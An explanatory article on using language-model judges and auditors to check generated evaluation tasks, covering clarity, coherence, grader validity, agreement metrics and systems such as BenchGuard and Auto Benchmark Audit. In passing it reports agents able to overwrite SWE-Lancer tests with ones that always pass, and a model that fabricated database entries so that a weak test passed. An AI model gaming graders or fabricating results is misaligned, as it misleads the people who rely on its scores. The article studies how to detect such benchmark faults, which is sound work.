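# Language-model judges of generated evaluation tasks: rating clarity and coherence, and inspecting the grader

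## What a generated evaluation task contains and what a judge is asked about it

An evaluation task is an exercise for an AI system and a way to mark the result. Developers gather tasks into benchmarks and compare systems by the share of tasks each one passes. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write these tasks. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes producing about a million from public code repositories, more than any team can read. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of coding benchmarks, reports that human checking takes about an hour and costs about $100 per task. Developers therefore often have a second language model, the judge, check the tasks, and they keep the ones it approves.

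Mistakes at this stage affect the scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for agents, which are models that do a job by running commands and using tools. Seven of the ten had graders that could misreport success, and seven had faults in the tasks. Such problems can change an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

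### The parts of a task

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can summarise data. An invented task for this purpose might have four parts:

- Task text: "The file sales.csv lists a shop's sales for one year. Write the names of the three best-selling products to top3.txt, one per line."
- Environment: a container (a sealed-off copy of a small computer system) that holds sales.csv, with the product, the number of units and the price for each sale.
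- Grader: a script that opens top3.txt and compares it, line by line, with three stored names.
- Reference solution: a short program by the task's author that adds up the revenue for each product and writes out the top three.

Real tasks for agents have the same structure. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Each task is a folder with an instruction file, a container definition, a reference solution and a set of tests. Simpler tasks need fewer parts. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), the generator starts from a "Hello World" task that tells the model to repeat a greeting exactly and grades the answer by string comparison.

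A grader can also be an answer key, or a language model that marks submissions against a written rubric. Some authors write the grading rule as a structured specification, a set of named fields or logical conditions kept separate from the program that applies it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a model makes at a task a trial, and the full record of that attempt, including commands and outputs, a transcript or trajectory.

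### How a model writes one

Wu and colleagues give the generating model a script or document from a code repository, along with a sample task. The model infers a request that would lead somebody to run that script. It returns the task text and the test code in two named fields. Because the model writes both in one reply, an assumption it leaves out of the text can still end up in the test.

Pi and colleagues generate tasks in two ways. In the first, the model adapts an existing problem, for instance from scientific computing, by adding file paths and output formats, making up input data and writing tests. In the second, it invents a scenario that combines three to five skills from a prepared list, such as graph search or log parsing. Each subject area has one ready-made container. The pipeline generates no reference solutions, because Pi and colleagues consider correct ones too difficult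 to produce without human verification. A task may therefore come with no evidence that any submission passes its grader.

Running models on the tasks only partly fills that gap. Wu and colleagues obtained about five verified trajectories per hundred generated tasks, and they attribute the low rate to hard tasks and strict filtering. Broken tasks would also lower the rate, and it is impossible to tell from the rate alone whether they did. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails all of many trials, the task is more often at fault than the model.

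### Clarity, coherence and four separate questions

A task is clear if its text gives a competent reader enough information to know unambiguously what is wanted. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* applies a strict version of this standard, under which a task is underspecified if a reader could learn a necessary detail only from the tests or the reference solution. The sales task fails this standard because "best-selling" could refer to units or revenue, and only the reference solution shows which is meant.

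Coherence here means that the parts of a task agree with one another and with the ability the task is meant to test. Some developers use the word more narrowly. *JarvisGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of work across several devices, defines a coherent task as one that is logically consistent and has no superfluous steps. A high coherence score under that definition gives no information about the grader.

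A single "quality" score often merges four questions, and a task can do well on some of them and badly on others.

Clarity means that the text is understandable. Anthropic's practical test for this is that two experts in the subject, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a submission passes.

A judge is asked whether the parts of a task agree, because each part can look reasonable by itself. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports contradictions in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks that had already been through several rounds of human review. One task text named a data file recorded at 1000 Hz, but the reference solution read a different file, recorded at 100 Hz. Another text asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searched the list for the ordinary name "Foscarnet".

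The judge is asked whether the grader accepts all correct solutions and only those. Zhu and colleagues use the term outcome validity for the requirement that a positive result indicates success. Some graders are too strict and others are too weak. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gives an example of a too-strict grader from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and change requests in Python projects. The task was to mark a feature of the Django web framework as outdated, but the test accepted only one exact wording of the warning, which was not in the task text, so a correct solution with different wording would fail. In the sales task, the script is too strict if it requires a ranking from first to third, since the text mentions no order. It would be too weak if it only checked that there were three lines.

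A judge can be asked whether the task measures the intended ability. Zhu and colleagues define task validity as the condition that a model can solthe task if and only if it has that ability. They found a failure in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks without any knowledge of ticketing rules. The sales task would fail in a similar way if sales.csv had only one row per product and was sorted by revenue, because a model could copy the first three names without summarising anything.

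This last question also concerns more than the single task. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes the relevant idea from psychological testing, construct validity, which is whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. Face validity is a weaker condition, requiring only that the test look like a fair representation of the phenomenon at first sight. Content validity requires that the test cover every important aspect of it. A judge reading one task can give an opinion on face validity, but content validity is a property of the whole set, and assessing it requires that somebody has said what the set is for. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, looked for such statements in nine current coding benchmarks. They set one aside for lack of information and found an explicit statement of the ability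 being measured in only two of the other eight.

### Which files answer which question

| Question | What the judge needs to see | What can remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text understandable? | The task text | Whether a missing detail affects the grade |
| Do the parts agree? | Text, environment, grader and any reference solution | Faults that appear only when the task runs |
| Does the grader accept all and only correct solutions? | Text and grader, preferably with sample submissions or trajectories | Solutions that nobody has tried |
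| Does the task measure the intended ability? | All of these, a statement of the ability, and the other tasks in the set | Whether scores predict performance elsewhere |

A judge that sees only the task text cannot assess the grader. Wu and colleagues score a sample of their tasks from 0 to 2 on each of four criteria. One criterion is "evaluability", or whether success can be verified objectively and reliably. Their prompt contains the task text but no test code, so a full mark on evaluability means that a sound test could exist, but the actual test may still be useless.

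Their own published examples include tasks whose text and test don't match. One task is to list all of a particular programme's course objectives from a database, but the test checks only that the output is a non-empty list whose entries have the right field names, so invented entries would pass. Another task sends the model through a maze to collect parts of a key. The test explores the maze itself, writes the key into the answer file and then checks that file, so the model's submission doesn't affect the comparison. A third task is to convert a file, but its test first runs a program named solver.py, which the text never mentions. A judge that read only the task text could find all three requests perfectly checkable.

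Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and the graders are correctly configured. *EvoProbe* (2026), which has models generate security challenges, cautions that a reference solution passing the scoring script is insufficient evidence that a model could solve the task from what it is allowed to see. This caution seems right. In the sales task, the reference solution passes because its author knew that "best-selling" meant revenue, but the tested model does not know this.

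### How a developer sets up a judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave the method its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Theirs was the first systematic study of the method, though they noted that others had already tried it. Their judges compared two chatbot answers, scored a single answer, or graded with a reference answer available. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. *RubricCraft* (2026) counts the paper among three works from 2023 with which model grading became standard.

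A judge of tasks works in much the same way as those judges of answers, except that its prompt contains the task, or some of its files, with a rubric that lists the criteria and explains the marks. The developer also has to choose a scale. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* asks for separate yes/no verdicts on whether the text is clear and whether the tests are adequate, each with a written reason. Chen and colleagues have their judge rate realism, coherence and evaluability from 1 to 5, and keep a task only if it gets a 5 on all three. *SkillGenBench* (2026) scores tasks on eight dimensions, each from 0.0 to 1.0, and sends failing tasks back to a model for repair along with the reasons they failed.

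*SWEPatchTest* (2026) condenses the judgment further, into one score. Its judge reads the issue description, the reference patch and the tests together and scores them from 0 to 100, with a cut-off at 80. The score covers how strong the tests' checks are, whether they avoid depending on one particular implementation, whether they fail on the faulty program, and whether they are relevant to the reported issue. A score of 70 could mean that the tests are too weak or too strict, which require opposite repairs. Separate verdicts with reasons are more useful to whoever has to fix the task. *SWEPatchTest* adds a manual review before the final selection of tasks.

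Judges also differ in how they access the files. Tu and colleagues put all four parts of a task into a single call. The prompt has the model go through the task text, the reference solution, the grading script, the specification and the environment, and then merge duplicate findings. The model gives each finding a severity level and a confidence figure, which Tu and colleagues warn against reading as a calibrated probability.

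*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent as the judge instead. The agent opens files with shell commands and rates faults in the instruction, the environment and the evaluation from 0 (no issue) to 2 (a major issue that makes the task unsolvable). A judge that searches several files for defects like this is often called an auditor. In a static audit it reads only the task's files, and in a trajectory audit it also reads records of models attempting the task.

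In some pipelines, the generating model also checks its own work. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) prompts the model to look for ambiguity, infeasible scoring criteria and unintended ways to score, and the prompt includes the result of an attempt at the task.

### Measuring how good a judge is

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, provides counts that can serve as an example. Its judge decides whether submissions, rather than tasks, meet given criteria, but the arithmetic is the same. A verdict of "fail" on a submission corresponds to "defective" on a task.

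| | Humans: fail | Humans: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: fail | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Judge: pass | 12 | 186 | 198 |
| Total | 76 | 202 | 278 |

Recall is the share of faulty items that the judge flags, here 64 of 76, or 84%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here 64 of 80, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that the judge flags, here 16 of 202, or 8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.82 here.

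Plain agreement between the judge and the humans is 250 of 278 items, or 90%. This figure overstates how good a judge is when one verdict dominates, since a judge that passed everything would still agree with the humans on 202 items, or 73%, while catching no faults. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the judge and the humans gave verdicts independently at their same overall pass and fail rates, they would agree on 59.6% of items. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.899 − 0.596) ÷ (1 − 0.596) = 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

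Precision depends heavily on how common defects are. If a judge with the same recall and false positive rate saw 1,000 tasks, 50 of them defective, it would catch about 42 of the defects and wrongly flag about 75 sound tasks, so its precision would drop to 36%. *ShellBench* chose its items partly based on the judge's own verdicts, so the recall and false positive rate measured on them may not hold for all the judge's decisions.

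### Four views of what a judge can do

One view is that reading the task text is enough for a first filter. The human raters in the study by Lu and colleagues also assessed tasks from a description, the instructions and a submission. Tu and colleagues represent a second view, that the judge should see the grader and every other file. A third view is that task authors should state the grading rule as an explicit specification. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) partly does this by keeping a structured task specification beside each instruction and having a model check both for completeness. The most demanding view is that somebody must run a grader as well as read it, as *VerifierBench* (2026) does with submissions already known to be right or wrong.

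These views differ on how much harder tests are to judge than task descriptions, how much a judge's biases distort the set of tasks it selects, and what its agreement with human raters shows.

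## The view that reading the task text is enough for a first filter

On this view, a judge should read each task's text and throw out the tasks that nobody could follow. The remaining tasks go to slower checks that run code, so the first filter does not have to find every fault.

The obvious argument for this view is that reading a task costs less than running it. Lu and colleagues spent about $450 on 5,000 rounds of task generation, roughly ten cents a round, which covered writing, reviewing and trying out the tasks. Running code at scale is more expensive. To make coding tasks from public software projects, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, built 583,809 containers at an average of 2.7 minutes each, using about 26,400 hours of machine time. A quick reading can avoid some of this work. Wu and colleagues trained a small model to score the code files in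 a repository for completeness. Containers built successfully for 19.5% of repositories scoring above 0.5, against 9% of randomly chosen ones.

Reading can also reveal that a task omits a necessary detail known only to the author of the reference solution, a fault that execution tends to miss. In SWE-bench, for example, human annotators found about 38% of 1,699 tasks underspecified, a share calculated from the figures below.

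Mistakes by a first filter also do fairly little harm. A defective task that gets through may still fail a later check, and a generator can replace a sound task that the judge rejected. Tasks from real bug reports are harder to replace, because new reports can't be produced on demand.

### Automated Capability Discovery

An early system of this kind is Automated Capability Discovery, which Lu and colleagues published in February 2025. One model, the "scientist", writes tasks for another, the "subject". In the main experiment GPT-4o played both parts. Each round has four steps:

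1. The scientist sees the code of an earlier task family and summaries of others, and writes a new family in Python. A family contains two related tasks, a function that produces the instructions and a function that returns a score of 0 or 1. The scoring function either checks the answer by program or passes it to a GPT-4o judge.
2. The scientist reviews its own work for up to five rounds. The prompt asks about faults such as ambiguity and includes the result of the subject's attempt. The system saves a family only if the scientist marks it as done.
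3. GPT-4o compares the new family with the five most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts each task five times, and the system counts a success rate of at least 60% as a pass.

After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 task families. The novelty filter had rejected many of the others, but it does not check whether a task is sound. Its prompt lists the task's subject area, difficulty and capability, and whether the subject model succeeded. A broken task that a strong model unexpectedly fails could therefore look more novel than a working one.

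That leaves the scientist's own review as the main protection against unclear text. The prompt allows tasks that the subject fails, as long as they are valid, so the scientist has to tell a hard task from a broken one. The scientist is also the model that wrote the task, so it may not notice its own assumptions.

### The survey of human raters

Lu and colleagues checked the results with a survey. They paid people who had used chatbots 25 cents per task and gave them up to two minutes for each. The raters saw a short description of the task, the capability it was supposed to measure, the exact instructions and GPT-4o's submission. They judged whether the instructions made sense and fitted the description, how hard the task was and whether the submission was correct.

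The human raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scoring agreed with their verdicts on the submissions with an F1 of 0.86, where the positive class is a successful submission. The scoring was slightly lenient, passing more submissions that the raters had failed than the reverse. Agreement was lower on tasks that the raters called very difficult. The human verdicts are also least reliable on these tasks, because two minutes is not long to check an answer that requires specialist knowledge.

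The raters did not see the scoring code, so the 92.2% is evidence only about the text and its fit with the stated purpose. It would be the same if every scoring function were broken. The F1 figure gives some indirect evidence about the scoring, but only for the submissions GPT-4o produced.

Two errors that Lu and colleagues publish show that a task can be scored wrongly even when a rater reading its text would have no reason to object. One task asks for the volume of a frustum, a cone with its top cut off, and requests all the steps. GPT-4o's answer, 490π/3 cubic units, is right, but the judge failed it. The likely cause is the instruction given to the subject, which was to reason first and then write a final answer after the word "Answer:". The system scored only what followed that word, so the judge probably never received the requested steps. The judge also failed the correct answer, 1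 and −2.5, to a task that asks for the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0.

### How the follow-up changed the filter

The 2026 follow-up, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, generates tasks alongside a changing population of small models. It keeps the novelty judge, which now compares each new task with its three nearest neighbours, and adds checks that run code. The scientist must attempt its own task, and the system runs the scoring function on the result. Programming errors go back to the scientist for correction, and logic errors lead to a revision of the task. For mathematical and coding tasks, the prompt also requires the scoring function to compute the correct answer where possible instead of relying on a judge. The system removes any task that no model in the population can solve and restores the task it was derived from.

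These changes suggest that its developers no longer considered reading sufficient, even for short question-and-answer tasks. However, the last step removes sound tasks that are too hard for current models along with the impossible ones, and it lets through tasks whose graders accept anything.

Three expert reviewers rated 44 of 45 sampled new tasks correct (97.8%). The sample is too small to show an improvement over 92.2%, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to almost 100%. The reviewers were also told to look at the task definition and ignore possible implementation details. The added checks mostly concern implementation, so this study could hardly have detected their benefit.

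### A rubric for terminal tasks

The rubric of Wu and colleagues, which gives a task text 0 to 2 points for each of four qualities, is more specific than a single question about clarity:

- **Task soundness:** the task is consistent and achievable. A task that relies on unstated assumptions gets 1 point.
- **Evaluability:** somebody could verify success objectively.
- **Information sufficiency:** the text states all the inputs, constraints and assumptions about the environment. A task that requires guessing gets 0.
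- **Behavioural constrainedness:** the task requires real actions, so a model cannot simply make up the result.

The total, out of 8, can be high even when a task fails on one quality. A task with full marks on three qualities and none on information sufficiency scores 6, slightly above the average of 5.9 that an LLM judge gave to tasks from the best repositories. A developer who kept every task scoring 6 or more would keep some that nobody can do without guessing.

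For the human check, Wu and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by their source repository's quality score and drew 20 from each. People and an LLM judge rated all 100 tasks with the same rubric. Both gave higher marks to tasks from repositories with higher quality scores, and the human raters gave more than 5.5 points to most tasks from repositories scoring above 0.2.

This supports using the judge to compare large groups of tasks, but only weakly supports using it as a filter, because two raters can agree that one group is better on average and still disagree about most of the tasks in it. Wu and colleagues report the shared trend but give no figure for agreement on individual tasks. They also used the rubric only to measure quality, and selected the recorded attempts for their training data by running test code.

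Their published examples include tasks with readable texts but wrong files. One task is to extract a flag (a secret string) from a password-protected archive. The "archive" was a text file that listed both the password and the flag, so the model copied the flag. Another text refers to an image named sudoku_puzzle.png, but the folder contained chess_puzzle.png. The model could not read a puzzle from it and solved a different sudoku. In the course-objectives task described earlier, the database was empty, and the model created the tables, filled them with made-up sample data and then extracted that data. A judge could easily give that task's text full marks for behavioural constrainedness, since it asks for a real query on a real database.

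### Three judges for real bug reports

Badertdinov and colleagues used a text filter in a pipeline that produced 32,079 coding tasks in 20 programming languages. The task texts are reports that people wrote about real software, so they are less tidy than generated ones. The pipeline keeps a task only if three models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) all rate its text as adequate for implementation.

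The filter removed 8,300 of the 41,349 tasks that reached it, or 20%. It came after the first test runs, so it saved little machine time. This order may still have been sensible, because only 7% of the candidates remained after those runs. Although a single reading takes little compute, judging every candidate's text beforehand would have taken 14 times as many judge calls.

To choose a set-up, Badertdinov and colleagues compared judges with the human annotations behind SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Three people had rated each of 1,699 issue texts on a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means that the requirements are clear, 1 that there are gaps but also a sensible interpretation, 2 that the text is vague enough to leave the correct solution uncertain, and 3 that it is almost impossible to understand. A task counted as underspecified if at least one rater gave it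 a 2 or 3. In the results below, "positive" means underspecified.

| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models, baseline prompt** | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning setting | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
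| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Other prompts** | | | |
| Baseline rewritten with extra advice | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Baseline plus the solution and tests | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Prompt from SPICE, an earlier labelling system | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| **Ensembles, prompt from the first SWE-rebench** | | | |
| Single model | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
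| Three models, average score | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Three models, consensus | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The judges were usually right when they flagged a task as underspecified, but they seldom flagged one. The best prompt caught 40% of the underspecified tasks, and most set-ups caught less than a quarter. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 69%. The published figures imply that about 38% of the tasks were underspecified, so a judge that approved every task would have been right about 62% of the time.

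Badertdinov and colleagues wanted high precision, so they chose the prompt that includes the solution and the tests. Their judge therefore reads more than the task text, although it is still asked about the text. Recall was lower with the extra files, at 10% compared with 24% for the baseline. This may be because a vague report looks clearer to a reader who already knows the fix.

The choice of prompt makes a large practical difference. If 380 of 1,000 tasks are underspecified, a single judge with the chosen prompt would remove 38 of them and about 8 sound tasks, lowering the defective share only from 38% to 36%. With the rewritten prompt, the judge would remove 152 underspecified tasks and 78 sound ones, lowering the share to 30%. The chosen prompt's higher precision suits a developer who wants to keep as many tasks as possible for training, but a developer building a benchmark should probably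 accept the larger loss of sound tasks.

The low recall may not be a fixed limit. The human standard was strict, since one annotator out of three could make a task count as underspecified even if the other two also "missed" the problem. The judges were also models from the second half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Reading can also reveal the opposite fault, a text that gives too much away. Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 tasks with texts that a model wrote from a code change and its description. They tested this method on 509 code changes that had reference task texts. A judge flagged 23% of the generated texts for containing implementation details missing from the reference, and 2.4% for explicitly giving away the solution. This comparison requires a reference text, which most newly generated tasks lack.

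### What unanimity adds

Requiring several judges to agree can greatly reduce the number of defective tasks that pass a weak filter, if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose each of three judges passes 30% of defective tasks and 95% of sound ones, and the filter keeps a task only if all three pass it. With independent errors, the filter keeps 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the defective tasks and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of the sound ones.

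If 200 of 1,000 tasks are defective, one judge would leave 60 defective tasks among the 820 that remain, or 7.3%. Three independent judges would leave about 5 among 691, or 0.8%, but they would also discard 114 sound tasks instead of 40. Most developers would accept that loss if they could generate more tasks.

The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose instead that no judge can detect 40 of the 200 defects, and that each judge misses 20 of the other 160. Each judge still misses 60 defects, or 30%, as before. Three judges together now miss those 40 and almost none of the others, so 20% of the defects remain instead of 2.7%. Adding more judges would not catch the 40, but it would reject more sound tasks. The calculation also assumes that the judges see each task only once, and the result would be different if a generator rewrote each task until it passed.

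The judges are likely to share errors because they usually get the same prompt and files, and because models trained on similar text may fill a gap with the same plausible assumption. In the sales task, three judges might all take "best-selling" to mean units sold and see no ambiguity. If the fault is in a file that none of them received, they will all miss it.

The results of Badertdinov and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their "consensus" set-up caught 6% of underspecified tasks, while a single model with the same prompt caught 22%. The set-up apparently removed a task only when all three judges objected, since a filter that removes a task whenever any judge objects should catch at least as many as each judge alone. If three judges with 22% recall worked independently, all three would object to only about 1% of the underspecified tasks. The actual 6% suggests that the judges tend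 to catch the same defects, and therefore also to miss the same ones.

The assumed miss rate of 30% is optimistic too. With the baseline prompt, the pipeline's three models caught 24%, 18% and 10% of the underspecified tasks. Even if no two models caught the same task, together they would catch 52% and miss 48%. The other assumption is realistic, since the figures for gpt-oss-120b imply that it passed about 95% of sound tasks.

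Some faults became visible only when a model read the task text together with the tests. Badertdinov and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b read the issue text, tests and reference solution and label problems such as tests that require a function name missing from the text. They then matched tasks labelled clean with tasks labelled problematic by programming language and size of the code change. GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean tasks and 6% of the problematic ones within three attempts. Some of that gap may reflect differences in difficulty that the matching did not remove, but it is large enough to make the tests worth reading.

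## The view that the judge should see the grader and every other file

On this view, the judge should see the task text, the environment, the grader and the reference solution together and compare them. A judge that reads only the task text misses too much, because many defects are inconsistencies between files that each look sound.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a typical case from a benchmark of long programming tasks. One task was to make the security scanner vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the program was supposed to use the name of its folder. Two agents therefore reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", because the reference solution removed the ending, but the task description didn't mention this step. Once it did, all five systems in a later comparison solved the task. Dan and colleagues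 repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. In 141 of them, the main defect was that the tests enforced a requirement missing from the description, and in another 15 the description contradicted the tests.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had similar problems, although its 89 tasks had already been through human review, model-assisted review and attempts to cheat the graders. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired 28 of the tasks, and in 16 of these the task text did not match the tests. One task is to write a single file that works as a program in both C and Python. Its test required the folder to contain nothing else, so a correct solution failed if the agent had left a compiled copy beside it. After the repair, the average pass rate on this task rose from 5% to 80%.

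A mismatch between files can also make a task too easy. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, does not fully separate the agent from the tests, so an agent can replace the tests with one that always passes and get a perfect score. This can happen even when the text and the tests contain no mistakes.

Tu and colleagues suggest that authors miss such defects because people who have worked out one solution tend to stay with it, and people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. An author who has just written the reference solution therefore treats its choices as obvious and leaves them out of the text. Rereading may not help, because the author fills the same gap again without noticing.

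A judge that has read the reference solution could have the same problem. This may be why Badertdinov and colleagues' judge caught fewer underspecified texts when its prompt included the solution and tests. However, that judge had to give a verdict on the text, whereas supporters of full access want the judge to list inconsistencies between the files.

### How BenchGuard compares the files

BenchGuard is the system in which Tu and colleagues put all four parts of a task into a single call to a language model. A few programmed checks run alongside it. The prompt sets out six phases:

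1. Work out from the text what output the task requires.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare its data, method and output format with the text.
3. Trace the grading script in the same way. Does it check what the text requests, accept every valid format and allow a sensible margin of error?
4. Look for information missing from the text. The model ignores details that a solver could discover in the environment, such as a column name, and keeps choices that a solver would have to guess, such as a statistical threshold.
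5. Check the environment for wrong paths, missing software and insufficient resources.
6. Merge the findings and report them.

In the last phase, two findings count as one defect if a single repair would remove both (the "one-fix test"). A finding counts as two defects if somebody could repair one part and leave the other (the "split test").

In the sales task from earlier, phase 2 would show that the reference solution ranks products by revenue. Phase 4 would then check whether a solver could discover this. A solver could not, because the file holds both units and prices, so BenchGuard should report a defect in the text.

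Each finding gets one of 14 labels:

| Where the defect is | Possible defects |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong method; wrong data; wrong output format |
| Grader | Tied to one way of solving the task; checks something other than what the text requests; rejects some valid formats; wrong margin of error; ignores randomness in the results |
| Text | Missing information; contradiction; impossible as written |
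| Environment | Missing or conflicting software; wrong paths; insufficient resources or network access |

The prompt has the model attribute a defect to the text when it could belong to either the text or the reference solution. Tu and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that vague instructions cause most such defects. BenchGuard's counts therefore partly reflect the rule, so a high share of text defects is weak evidence that reference solutions are sound.

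### A list of drugs and two missing samples

Comparing the task text with the grading script reveals the mismatch over drug names in ScienceAgentBench. The text specifies an ordered list of drugs with one SMILES string per line. A model that follows this format might write OC(=O)P(=O)(O)O for the antiviral drug foscarnet. The script searches the line for the word "Foscarnet", doesn't find it and fails the submission. A model that writes ordinary drug names instead can pass.

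The format in the task text seems clear, and the grading script's check for a particular drug seems reasonable on its own. A judge would find the defect only by checking whether the script would accept what the text requests. Tu and colleagues suggest changing the script or asking for drug names instead.

The other case comes from BIXBench, a set of 205 bioinformatics tasks. The task's question is about "all significantly differentially expressed genes", meaning genes whose activity differs reliably between groups of samples. The reference solution drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis, but the task text doesn't mention them. A solver who keeps all the samples may get a different answer and fail.

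All five models that Tu and colleagues tried flagged the missing samples as a serious problem, but human experts who had re-reviewed the task did not. Tu and colleagues think the solution's author probably had a good scientific reason for removing the samples. They classify the case as a strong possible inconsistency rather than a confirmed defect. Even a justified removal would be a problem for this task, because the solver cannot know about it.

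### How many known defects BenchGuard recovered

Tu and colleagues tested five models on 12 known defects in ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks, and 24 known issues in a 50-task subset of BIXBench, where independent experts had revised 17 tasks. Another model decided whether a finding had the same root cause as a known defect. The table counts only exact matches.

| Model | 12 defects, files only | 12 defects, with an agent's program | 24 issues, files only | Findings on the 50 BIXBench tasks | Cost of those 50 tasks |
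|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 58.3% | 66.7% | 45.8% | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.3% | 58.3% | 37.5% | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.3% | 91.7% | 54.2% | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five, findings pooled | 91.7% | 100% | 83.3% | 383 | $14.38 |

The figures for the 12 defects are a poor measure of recall, because the set includes only defects that BenchGuard's own audits found and the benchmark's authors then confirmed. If ScienceAgentBench contained 40 defects and the audits found only these 12, a model that recovered 10 of the 12 would score 83%, but its true recall would be 10 of 40, or 25%.

 

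The authors' confirmation is good evidence that the 12 defects are real. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a corrected version that the ScienceAgentBench team later released, which fixes nine unclear texts, two wrong reference programs and one redundant reference result. The fixes raised success rates modestly, from 6.5% to 8.2% for the small model Qwen3-8B and from 14.7% to 15.0% for Qwen3-32B.

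The BIXBench issues are a fairer test, because the experts made their revisions without BenchGuard. The best single model found 13 of the 24 issues, and the five models together found 20. When two other models did the matching, the pooled total was 19 with one and 17 with the other. Tu and colleagues checked every exact match behind the figure of 20 by hand and found no mistakes.

However, this set contains almost nothing about graders. The text lacked information in 21 of the 24 issues, and the reference solution was wrong in the other three. The figures of 54% and 83% therefore measure how well models find gaps in a text by comparing it with a solution, not how often they notice a bad grading script.

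An agent's program helped on ScienceAgentBench because it gave the judge a second, independent reading of the text. The prompt warns the judge not to assume the program is correct. On BIXBench, where the judge got only short summaries of the agents' work, Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 45.8% to 66.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 54.2% to 33.3%.

### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

Auto Benchmark Audit (Wang et al., May 2026) uses two agents to audit benchmarks. Benchmarks store their tasks in very different ways, so an "evidence collector" first downloads the code and data and works out what counts as a task. It then writes a script that produces a uniform record for each task, with its text, its reference answer and the locations of its tests, solution and environment.

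The auditor, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, starts a new session for each task. It opens the files with shell commands, must cite a file for every claim, and also proposes a repair. A static audit costs about $0.60 per task on average.

To set the severity, the auditor imagines giving only the text to five experienced developers and judges whether most of them could produce a solution that passes the tests.

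- **0, no issue:** They could, or they would fail only because the work is hard. A vague text also scores 0 if its expected approach is standard in the field.
- **1, minor:** A competent developer could close the gap with some effort, for example by consulting documentation, but some would choose another reasonable reading and fail.
- **2, major:** The text omits something that no expertise could supply, or the tests are too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else.

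The thought experiment makes the auditor set aside what it has learned from the solution, which is a sensible guard against the author's mistake. It is less useful for graders that are too weak, because all five developers would pass a test that accepts anything. The auditor has to catch such a test by following the separate instruction to look for tests that are too broad.

### What the large audit found

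Wang and colleagues ran static audits on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety and alignment.

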